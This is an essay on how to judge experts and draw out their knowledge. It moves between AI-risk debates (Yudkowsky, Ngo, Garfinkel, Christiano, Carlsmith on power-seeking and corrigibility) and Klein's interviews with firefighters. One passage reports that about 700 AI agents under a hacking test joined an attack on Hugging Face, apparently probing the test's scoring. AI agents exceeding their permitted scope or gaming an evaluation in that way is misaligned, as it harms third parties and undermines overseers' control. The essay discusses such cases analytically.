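If a follower accepts 90% of the guru's claims, whether true or false, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds that a claim is true unchanged. If someone else accepts 90% of the guru's true claims but only 45% of the false ones, the ratio is 2, so their agreement doubles the odds. That holds even if they got the idea from the guru, as long as they then looked for problems with it.

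Listeners often can't tell whether a speaker has checked a claim. In 2022, a data scientist in Finland described her struggle to form a view on AI risk. She helped run a local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many people in it took the risk very seriously. She had a master's degree and years of work in machine learning, but for a long time she told people that she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Even so, someone in the group took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and seemed unconvinced.

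When she did start reading, it often left her more confused. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, although three people with backgrounds in machine learning told her that it had deeply influenced them. Friends sent her links that didn't settle their disagreements. Eventually she asked what they had read before they were convinced, and the most common answer was that they had always found the subject important. They may have been right, but if they had always believed it, the articles they sent her weren't what had convinced them, and she could have read for years without finding the generator of their belief.

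She also noticed that she had begun to discuss AI safety as a version of herself who fitted in better, and that only this version's opinions changed. Anyone who counted her as a convert or a critic based on those conversations would have mistaken that version's opinions for her own.

*The problem of graceful deference* (2025), by the LessWrong writer Tsvi, gives an insider's account of borrowed opinions in the field. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave them a chain of reasons about what kinds of agents are possible and how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. His original answer was also true, but it made it look as if two people had reached the same judgment independently. Tsvi thinks this kind of deference helped lead the field to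 put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI.

He doesn't expect people to stop deferring, since nobody can become an expert on most of the questions they care about. He just wants them to say when they are deferring. If four colleagues say they expect AGI soon because Alice does, a listener can examine Alice's reasons and find out whether she really does expect it.

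Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, objected in the comments that anyone who planned to spend a career on AI safety could have studied these questions themselves. He said he had pointed out several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes at the time, such as believing that a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategy, and that people wrongly assumed he was equally good at choosing a strategy. Tsvi replied that even one of these questions could take a whole career. He still considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but said that deferring to him had gone badly. Openness would have helped other people count opinions correctly, but it wouldn't have told Tsvi whether decision theory was worth his time.

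### Practice and feedback

A listener can also ask whether the expert has had a chance to learn. Gary Klein studied professionals such as firefighters, whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman studied how people's judgments go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that trusting an intuition requires an environment regular enough to predict and a person who has had an opportunity to learn its regularities. An expert's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is right. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as poker does. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people need immediate and accurate feedback to learn from experience, and that they can get it only if the task is predictable.

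Suppose two surveyors have each inspected a thousand houses. One works for an insurance company and goes back whenever a wall moves. The other writes reports for buyers and never sees the houses again. Both may feel equally sure about a crack, but only the first has found out which cracks mattered. If owners always pull down the walls he condemns, though, even the first surveyor never learns how many would have stood.

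Forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly on both conditions. Nobody has watched a series of superhuman AIs to see which ones turned against their developers, and the first clear feedback might be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn from it. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that a strong feeling of doom deserves little weight, however long the person has studied AI, but a strong feeling that everything will be fine deserves no more.

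Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that these conditions apply to intuitions, and that he is offering an argument. An engineer can calculate that a new kind of bridge will collapse under its load without having seen one collapse. This is a good reply for the parts of the argument that Yudkowsky can write out. But when he could only wonder how Ngo could look at a cat and not see consequentialism, he was relying on a trained intuition, and the listener needs to know what trained it. The money exercises he recommended give good feedback, but only about imaginary agents.

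### Reading a track record

When experts have no record of predictions, *Evaluating expertise* suggests looking at how they reach their views. If they have one, Goldman thought that record might be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to tell on the day.

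Suppose a forecaster answers ten independent yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. We want to compare the hypothesis that they are right 80% of the time with the hypothesis that they are flipping coins. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong one by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The whole record gives

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9

or about 7 to 1 in favour of the 80% forecaster. A listener who started at even odds should now be about 87% sure that the forecaster is reliable. One who started out thinking that only one such forecaster in ten was reliable, and that the rest were guessing, should be at about 43%.

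This assumes that the listener has seen every forecast. Suppose the forecaster made twenty and hid the other ten, only two of which were right. The full record is then ten right out of twenty, which favours coin-flipping by about 87 to 1. A critic can mislead people just as badly by showing only the failures.

Vague forecasts cause similar trouble. Suppose six of the ten were right, two were wrong, and two could count either way. Without either making an arithmetic error, a supporter who counts the vague ones as successes gets 7 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, while a critic who counts them as failures gets about 2.3 to 1 in favour of coin-flipping.

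The questions also have to be independent. If all eight successes followed from a single guess that computers would get faster, they count as one success, and one success with two failures favors coin-flipping by almost 4 to 1.

Winning a bet doesn't always mean much either. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits Yudkowsky with winning one against Paul Christiano about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano had put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. If we take Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, the result favours his view by 2 to 1, but he had also thought it unlikely.

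Nobody can build a record of correct forecasts about human extinction, because no one would be left to check them. To judge Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will cause human extinction, listeners have to look at his other predictions and guess how far that record applies to this one.

### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued that newcomers should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. Yudkowsky was by then saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because of who held it. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was in the low-to-mid single digits per cent.

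Much of his evidence is a list of dramatic forecasts by Yudkowsky. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his small team would develop an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself, without needing much computing power. Hanson emphasized computing power and data more, and both have since turned out to be central, though he also praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

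Garfinkel also accused Yudkowsky of treating early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disavowed his pre-2003 work, but Garfinkel thought this was mainly because it had neglected the alignment problem.

Garfinkel said his examples were cherry-picked, and a commenter on the LessWrong link-post asked why he hadn't chosen them fairly. The selection is a serious weakness because we don't know how many forecasts the failures came from. It is also hard to say how overconfident Yudkowsky was, because he called the nanotechnology date his "own guess" and attached no probability to it. But the failures count against the view that Yudkowsky has an exceptional record, and the failed nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his present forecast about AI.

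Richard Ngo objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He thought most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. He also thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities.

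Ngo thought the exact probabilities rarely mattered, and Rohin Shah disagreed. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Work on preventing a pandemic that could end humanity is only useful if AI doesn't end humanity first. Someone who accepts 99.99% should therefore value this work at one ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who accepts 50% should value it at half.

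Ngo answered that people should defer to whole worldviews rather than individual numbers. They should work out what each worldview implies they should do, then find a compromise between the plans. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of perhaps 15% or 20%, and expected that many of the projects it favoured would take little away from plans based on the other worldviews. Shah pointed out that cutting a worldview's weight from 50% to 30% would still redirect a fifth of someone's resources.

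Ngo's method suits people who already understand several worldviews. To apply Yudkowsky's worldview to a new situation, a newcomer would need the model behind his recommendations, which Ngo himself hadn't fully acquired after many hours of talking to him. Without it, the newcomer would have to keep asking Yudkowsky. Garfinkel's advice is easier to follow, but nobody can work out from his list of Yudkowsky's failures how much weight to give someone who also developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel later said he should either have defended that part of his case properly or dropped it, though he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

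### The 2021 predictions, five years on

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions partly to judge a theory he couldn't yet follow. He also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of anything in particular, and said his model was supposed to provide such predictions only in rare cases. He credited Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's abilities. But in the same session, Ngo and Yudkowsky said several things that people can now compare with what happened.

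Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable, correct science papers. He thought much the same about GPT-5, which he imagined as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. When he considered whether people might find any way to get such papers out of shallow systems within five years, he couldn't rule out a machine that did science by having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", but said it would surprise him.

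GPT-4 came out in 2023 and did not become a scientist, so the first forecast was right. The five years are now over, and the answer to the last question depends on the subject. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors.

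The evidence from other research is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

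Both men expected mathematics to need less deep thought than science, and the results so far fit that. Since they agreed, those results don't help a listener choose between them. Yudkowsky also expected people to make billions from narrow AI while world GDP carried on much as before. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), which is less than a thousandth of world GDP. That fits his prediction, although plenty of less alarming theories would have predicted it too.

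Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a real disagreement over how good AI could become at science without much general intelligence. Ngo thought such systems would outdo people of well below average ability. Yudkowsky suspected they would fall short of even those people, and Ngo said this sounded like a strong prediction. Today's systems are far better than such people at research mathematics. Either the prediction failed or these systems have a good deal of general intelligence, and neither man had said how to tell which.

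A critic can say that the outcome Yudkowsky would have found surprising has now happened. Successors to GPT-3 do original mathematics, and they haven't taken over the world. If they are shallow, then shallow thinking can achieve much more than he believed. A defender can reply that these systems are no longer shallow. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if people trained an AI until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, they would probably have trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". He also asked why something so powerful wouldn't notice that the world contained humans.

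The defender can also point to an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. To the defender, the agents treated other people's security as an obstacle, as Yudkowsky said a good planner would. The critic can reply that the test was badly contained and that the agents' goal was much smaller than taking over the world.

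Yudkowsky described both possibilities in 2021, so the defender's reading isn't an excuse invented afterward. But the two men hadn't agreed beforehand on a test for depth, so he could keep his theory whether or not AI learned to do science.

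## Interviewing experts and training others on their cases

Deciding how far to trust an expert doesn't teach a listener any of the expert's model. To learn the surveyor's model, the buyer has to question the surveyor well or practise on their cases, and probably both.

### The bottleneck in expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to put specialists' knowledge into programs called expert systems. One of the best known, Stanford's MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for severe infections by applying several hundred if-then rules, which had to come from doctors. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist, turn the answers into rules, run the program on some cases, then show the specialist the program's mistakes and ask for better rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in AI.

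In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) argued that knowing a catalogue of facts, rules and procedures doesn't make someone an expert, any more than knowing phonetics, syntax and vocabulary makes someone fluent in a language. They also thought that interviewers often forced experts to answer in an unnatural form. For example, an interviewer might ask for a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. An expert who doesn't think that way can still fill in the branches, but may have to make some of them up.

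Finding the right expert was hard too. The best people are often too busy for long interviews, and some dislike talking about their work. Employers may send whoever has the highest rank.

Some methods don't ask experts for their reasons. An interviewer can show a surveyor photographs of a few hundred cracked walls, record the verdicts, and fit an equation that predicts them from the width of the crack, the soil and so on. Klein and MacGregor warned that such an equation may predict the verdicts well without its weights matching anything in the expert's thinking. For example, if every willow in the photographs stood on clay, the interviewer couldn't tell from the equation whether the surveyor was reacting to the tree or the soil.

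Another method is to show the surveyor three walls and ask how two of them are alike but different from the third. This can bring out a distinction that the surveyor has never named, but it doesn't show how they use it.

### Why a hard case works better

If the buyer asks "how do you decide whether a crack is dangerous?", the surveyor may just recite a textbook rule, so it is better to ask about a particular wall. But Klein and MacGregor pointed out that experts handle ordinary cases automatically and have little to report about them. If the problem is completely new, the expert is a novice too, and the interview shows only how well they reason in general. The most useful cases are in between, unusual enough that the expert had to think, but ones they got through only because of experience.

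General questions can also assume a kind of thinking that the expert never did. Fire commanders told Klein and his colleagues that they rarely considered more than one option at a time, whereas textbook decision-makers list their options, score each one and choose the best. The commanders recognised a situation as typical of some kind, so they knew what to watch for, what to expect and how people usually respond. If they had time, they imagined responding that way and looked for problems.

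One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from a highway overpass. He thought of the usual harness, realised it wouldn't work, then thought of another standard piece of equipment and rejected that too. Next he thought of a ladder belt, ran through the rescue in his mind and went ahead. He never compared the options. If asked how he weighed the belt against the harness, he could easily have listed advantages that played no part in his decision.

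Klein's evidence for this comes from interviews about past events, and experts who made a quick comparison but didn't remember it would give the same accounts. Even without knowing whether a comparison took place, an interviewer can avoid suggesting one that the expert hasn't mentioned.

### The critical decision method

According to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website, Klein developed his interview method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco during a project on fire commanders for the US Army. The method belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues and decisions behind expert performance.

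The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor preferred one from the previous three months in which someone less experienced might have failed, and they were also interested in mistakes. The expert then tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible, partly so that the interviewer seems like a listener rather than an interrogator.

Next they go back over the incident and build a timeline of what happened, how long it took, and what the expert could see or hear at each point. The expert usually draws a map too. Going through the events again exposes gaps and contradictions, and may bring back details the expert left out the first time.

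The interviewer then looks for two kinds of moment on the timeline. One is when the expert's understanding of the situation changed. The other is when somebody could have acted differently, even if the expert never thought of doing so. Klein and MacGregor used several kinds of question about these moments:

| What the interviewer asks about | What such a question recovered |
|---|---|
| Cues | The colour of the smoke told a firefighter how hot the fire was |
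| Earlier cases | A commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard falling after its supports burned |
| Changes of goal | A firefighter might realise that a fire was too advanced to put out and evacuate the residents instead |
| What would have happened otherwise | Commanders at wildfires revealed what they had expected the fire to do |
| Missing information | Military officers wanted to know more exactly where the enemy and their own forces were |

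They also asked how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes were most likely. This question is particularly useful because experts tend to misjudge what a beginner lacks unless they are made to think about it. A surveyor who hasn't mentioned soil may answer that a trainee would have measured the crack without asking what the house stood on.

Hypothetical questions can help to catch a false explanation. Suppose the surveyor says they failed the wall because of the crack's width. The interviewer can ask whether they would have passed it if the crack had been half as wide. If the surveyor says no, because the crack stepped up the brickwork, the width can't be the whole reason. The surveyor is still only imagining what they would have done, so it would be better to show them a photograph of such a wall.

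The results can be used directly in training. Klein's group interviewed paramedics about how they recognised heart attack victims, including some who did not yet have the standard symptoms, and the list of cues became the basis for a training video. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* used the same method with thirty experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria, and identified 41 cues, sorted into types such as safety, the nature of the problem and the surroundings. A trainee could memorise all 41 and still not know which to attend to when two conflict, so the list is most useful together with the incidents it came from.

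### The commander's sixth sense

The best-known story from these interviews is about a fire commander in Cleveland. Malcolm Gladwell tells it in his book *Blink*, and the trade magazine Fire Engineering reprinted part of his version. Years earlier, as a lieutenant, the commander had answered a call to what seemed to be a routine fire in the kitchen at the back of a one-storey house. His crew sprayed water on the fire, but it didn't die down. In TD Magazine's version (2010), he suddenly shouted, "There's something wrong. Get out now!" Seconds later, the floor they had been standing on collapsed.

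The commander believed a sixth sense had saved him and his crew. Klein took him back through the incident and asked what he had noticed and what he would normally have expected. Three things had been wrong. The water should have had more effect on a small kitchen fire. The living room, where the crew were standing, was too hot for a fire of that size. It was also too quiet, because a fire giving off so much heat should have been loud.

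The main fire was in the basement, directly under the crew, and the commander hadn't known the house had one. The water was missing most of the fire, the heat was coming up through the floor, and the floor was muffling the noise. When he gave the order, the commander knew only that the fire wasn't behaving like a kitchen fire.

A trainee can learn to suspect a hidden fire when a room is hotter and quieter than the visible flames explain, but can't act on advice to have a sixth sense. A trainee who also learns why these signs suggest one can apply the idea elsewhere. For example, they might expect a fire inside a wall to give off heat without much noise, and water to seem to do nothing.

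We can't be sure that these cues caused the commander's decision, though. He was remembering a call from years before, and by then he knew about the basement. Anyone who understands fires could work out from a basement fire that the room would be hot and quiet. He may have done the same in the interview without realising it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave reasons that an outsider could have guessed.

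Whether this commander reacted to the heat and quiet matters less to a trainee than to a psychologist, because both are signs of a fire under the floor either way. To find out whether firefighters can use these signs, a trainer could give crews simulated kitchen fires that look the same but differ in heat and noise, then see which crews leave.

The story also doesn't show how often such feelings are wrong. If a commander pulls his crew out of a house and the floor holds, he has no rescue to describe, and he may have let the house burn down for nothing. An interviewer who asks for incidents where experience was decisive will hear about intuitions that worked. Daniel Kahneman, in a comment published by Edge, called Klein "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition", although he admired Klein's work and wanted more psychologists to be like him.

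The interviewer can add errors as well. If Klein had asked "was the room unusually quiet?", an obliging commander might have agreed, so it is safer to ask what he could hear. Language models could interview thousands of surveyors cheaply, but they might know enough about cracked walls to suggest the answers. A fair trial would compare a model with a trained human interviewer, using similar experts and incidents. It should count how many steps each recovers from an independently made list, and how many cues the interviewer mentioned before the expert did. It should then use new cases to test pupils who learned from each set of interviews, because the experts' enjoyment of the interviews would be weak evidence of how well they worked.

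### Whether pupils learn more

Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined the results of studies on training based on cognitive task analysis in a 2013 meta-analysis. They measured its advantage over training whose content came from other sources with a statistic called Hedges's *g*, which is roughly

(average score with the analysis − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for studies that have few participants. Across the studies, *g* was 0.871. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of almost 9 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil from the first group would do better than about 81% of the second.

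This is a large effect for any kind of teaching, but it comes from a fairly small number of studies. If trainers who got disappointing results were less likely to publish them, the true effect is smaller. The effect also varied substantially with the method of analysis and the kind of training. Practitioners run these interviews in their own ways, so a particular trainer can't predict their own results from the average.

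We also can't tell from the average why pupils did better. The interviews may have recovered knowledge that experts couldn't otherwise have put into words, or they may just have made the lessons more complete, since surgeons who teach without such help leave out more than half of the steps. If the lessons were just more complete, a checklist written by several surgeons might do almost as well. And a pupil who gains 9 points by remembering more steps may still not know how to handle a case the lesson didn't cover.

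### Practising on someone else's cases

Recognising an unfamiliar case takes practice. Klein suggests giving trainees many situations an hour, for several hours a day, over days or weeks. Trainees who will have to decide quickly on the job should also decide quickly in training. Most cases should be common ones, with various kinds of rare case mixed in, so that trainees learn what is typical.

Apprentices get something like this naturally, but slowly. Suppose a certain fault appears in one house in 200, and an apprentice visits 400 houses a year with a surveyor. The apprentice will see the fault twice a year on average, but has about a 13% chance of not seeing it at all in the first year. With photographs and notes from past surveys, they could study twenty examples in an afternoon. But someone who had seen only those twenty would start to see the fault in houses that don't have it, so the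 training needs to include common cases too.

Apprenticeship has other advantages. The apprentice can touch the wall, smell the damp, and see the surveyor do things that neither of them would have thought to mention. As with Collins's laser builders, working beside someone who can do the job may be the only way to learn some of it. But the apprentice can't easily tell which of the surveyor's habits matter, and may copy the useless ones too.

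Apprentices learn more from each wall if they commit to a verdict before they hear the surveyor's. Otherwise, the surveyor's answer may seem obvious in hindsight, and the apprentices will never find out that they would have said something else. Klein later used this idea in a training method called ShadowBox. Trainees read about an incident, rank the possible actions at each decision point and write down their reasons. Then they see how a panel of experts ranked the same actions and why.

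A simple count of agreements can be misleading. Suppose a surveyor condemns 10 walls out of 100. An apprentice who passes every wall without looking at it will agree with the surveyor 90 times. Another apprentice condemns 8 of the 10 bad walls but also 12 good ones, and so agrees with the surveyor 86 times (on 8 bad walls and 78 good ones). The second apprentice has the lower score but has learned much more about cracks. A better exercise would use equal numbers of good and bad walls, or score the two kinds separately.

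### Stating the method or correcting the mistakes

Yudkowsky and Ngo's discussions led to an argument about how to teach judgment of this kind. In the comments under one of the logs, Yudkowsky said that people should trust ideas like probability theory on different grounds from theories like Newton's, but that explaining why would take a series of essays he had no time to write. Adam Shimi, a researcher who studied how people in alignment reach their conclusions, was baffled that Yudkowsky would drop the project. He thought the essays would let more people either accept Yudkowsky's position or find real problems with it.

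Shimi drew a comparison with P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Researchers have proved that certain types of argument can't answer it, which lets them quickly dismiss many attempted proofs. Similarly, Yudkowsky seemed able to see at a glance that a proposal for aligning AI would fail. Shimi wanted Yudkowsky to say what he was looking for, so that other people could use it too and test whether it was right.

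Ngo didn't expect the essays to help much. Yudkowsky had already written at great length about how to think, and much less about particular problems in AI safety. He had said his biggest mistake in that writing was not realising that the difficulty lay in "figuring out how to practice it, not knowing the theory". Ngo thought Yudkowsky would do better to correct the specific mistakes that alignment researchers were making, until they had seen enough examples to generalise. Ngo added that philosophers of science had done very little to improve science, and asked why experts on knowledge weren't making breakthroughs in every field.

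Shimi answered that people had already tried specific corrections, and that Yudkowsky kept repeating himself without anyone understanding him any better. Shimi wanted a researcher who had done the work to describe how he did it, as physicists and biologists often had while founding their subjects. He was not asking for advice from philosophers outside the field. He thought people needed both theory and practice.

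Ngo is probably right that a general account wouldn't be enough. Asking Yudkowsky "How do you judge alignment proposals?" is very close to asking "How do you decide whether a crack is dangerous?", and he might answer with a plausible theory that isn't what he actually uses. But corrections have a weakness too. If Yudkowsky tells someone that their plan will fail, they may fix the one problem he mentioned and miss whatever made him suspicious. Ngo did something like this when he answered an objection by proposing a slightly different planner.

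The critical decision method offers a compromise that neither Shimi nor Ngo discussed. An interviewer could pick a proposal that Yudkowsky rejected and ask him when he first thought it would fail, what he had just read, what he expected to find next, and what a newcomer would have missed. The interviews would give Ngo the examples he wanted and Shimi a clearer view of Yudkowsky's method. After a few dozen of them, researchers could try to predict Yudkowsky's verdicts on proposals they hadn't seen him judge.

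### When nobody sees the outcome

The commander found out within seconds that he had been right to leave the house, but alignment researchers get no such feedback on their plans for superhuman AI. Ngo mentioned this lack of feedback as a reason to collect Yudkowsky's judgments, if Yudkowsky's intuitions were correct.

Even choosing whom to interview is harder without outcomes to judge experts by. Klein and MacGregor suggested that one person is more expert than another if they know about all the same causes and some additional ones. In a field where nobody can check whether the causes are real, people could rank highest by inventing them.

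Practice also becomes riskier, because it brings pupils' answers closer to the expert's whether or not the expert is right. Suppose an expert is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions, and a pupil learns to give the same answer 95% of the time, with the disagreements falling at random. The pupil will be right 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59% of the time, but judging by the 95% agreement, the pupil would think the training had gone extremely well.

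One remedy is to practise on cases where the answer doesn't come from the expert. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested such a case in the same comments. Many bacteria can turn one substance into another and back, and both reactions may use energy, so a bacterium that did both at once would waste it. Wentworth used expected utility theory to extend this idea to the cell's whole chemistry. He predicted that at any moment one could assign a value to every substance, including those that carry energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

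For example, suppose substance A is worth 3, substance B is worth 4, and converting either into the other takes energy worth 0.5. Turning A into B uses up 3.5 and produces 4, so the cell may do it. Turning B into A uses up 4.5 and produces 3, so the cell should suppress it.

Wentworth said he hadn't seen any experimental results on this, so it was a real prediction. If a cell broke the rule, he would expect the apparent waste to have a purpose, such as letting the cell respond quickly to a change. Shimi worried that this would let the theory explain away any result. Wentworth replied that if people looked for a purpose and found none, that would count very heavily against expected utility theory. Ngo thought that gathering more examples like this was one of the most promising ways to help others understand what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism.

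The exercise may not teach the right concept, though. Wentworth considered consequentialism and consistent utilities two different things, while Ngo thought Yudkowsky saw them as very closely related. A pupil who learned to predict the chemistry of bacteria perfectly would also still have to guess how much of it applied to AI.

Existing AI systems are a closer match. Yudkowsky and his pupils could each write down what a system will do after a certain kind of training, and then somebody could train the system and check. This would show whether the pupils had learned his way of predicting and whether it was worth learning. But the results would be weaker evidence about the deeper-thinking systems that worry Yudkowsky most.

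## Putting a whole model in writing

Few people can spend months working through an expert's cases, so most of an expert's audience can only read about the expert's model. The logs of Yudkowsky's talks with Ngo worked badly for those readers, because Yudkowsky had tailored his answers to Ngo. But he and others have also tried to write out the case for worrying about AI so that anyone can follow it.

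### Forty-three reasons

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives 43 numbered points about why he expects AI to kill everyone. He had tried and failed several times to write an organised version. Readers have different ideas about why humanity would survive, and each wants a different point answered first. Some get angry if he starts elsewhere. So he published what he called a poorly organised list of rants. One reader then wrote *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* to put the points in a clearer order.

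Because the points are numbered, a reader who thinks that several AIs would keep each other in check can go straight to points 34 and 35, and a critic can say exactly which point is wrong. But a list makes it hard to see how much one point depends on another. In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on an exact goal needn't produce a system that pursues that goal. His evidence is that natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, and humans mostly pursue other things. A reader who decides that evolution is a bad guide to AI training has to work out alone that this also weakens points 15, 21 and 22.

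Some of the points state conclusions but omit most of the argument. Yudkowsky covers the red and blue cars in a single sentence, although Ngo hadn't accepted the comparison after hours of discussion.

Yudkowsky didn't expect the list to pass on his model. In point 41, he wrote that a peer of his would have to be able to write it from scratch, unprompted. This is a much harder version of his old test of whether you could regenerate a piece of knowledge you had lost, because the person must produce the answer before ever seeing it. He admitted in point 39 that the ability he wanted was opaque to him and that he didn't know how to train it in others.

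People might have that ability and still never write such a list. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's list mostly rhetoric or teaching, and saw no reason for other researchers to have made writing one a priority. He pointed to a report from his own research centre with at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He estimated that about half of the ten overlapped with Yudkowsky's.

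In the comments, Yudkowsky challenged another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, to name difficulties missing from his own list. Hubinger named five off the top of his head. One was that nobody can verify that a model is safe without access to its training process, even with perfect tools for looking inside the finished model. Yudkowsky urged him to expand the five into a much longer list, though he thought his own difficulties were more central. Hubinger still didn't strictly meet the test in point 41, because Yudkowsky had prompted him, but the prompt didn't contain any of the answers.

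Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky was far more confident than his arguments justified. For example, Yudkowsky considers corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) close to unworkable, partly because MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for such an agent. Christiano replied that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Suppose a small group would fail at 95% of solvable problems and at all unsolvable ones. Its failure on a given problem would then multiply the odds that the problem is unsolvable by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which is very weak evidence.

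Christiano's reply has a similar weakness. It lists 27 disagreements that he acknowledged were "mostly stated without argument", so a reader of both documents can learn where the two experts disagree without learning how to decide between them.

Ngo commented that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he wouldn't have found them so hard to explain. The same criticism would be unfair to a surveyor, whose knowledge comes from inspecting hundreds of walls. But nobody has had any feedback on superhuman AI, so near-certainty about it has to rest mostly on reasoning, which people can usually write down. Christiano made a related point about mathematicians, who may develop good intuitions about theorems from years of proving them but settle their disagreements with proofs.

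### Six premises and a number

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out his argument in a more orderly form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke it into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, and gave each a rough probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Nate Soares later gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities in his critique, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

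| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% | 95% |
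| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplying his six estimates:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He called it a "highly-unstable" estimate, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell from it which premises he had changed his mind about.

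The table shows much more clearly than the totals where Carlsmith and Soares disagree. Proportionally, they differ most on how hard it is to build safe systems and on whether the damage would grow until humanity lost power. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for just those two premises, his total would rise from 5% to 27%. Other writers can also match their own arguments to his, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does in a table, with a warning that the two sets of claims are closely related but not identical.

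But the 40% for the third premise summarizes many pages about how people might control an AI's goals, abilities and circumstances. Someone who remembered only the number could redo the multiplication, but they would need those pages to work out how to change the 40% if a better training method came along.

Soares thought that splitting the argument into steps had pushed Carlsmith's answer down. People like to look reasonably uncertain at every step. If they say about 50% each time, three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues call this the multi-stage fallacy. Their standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%.

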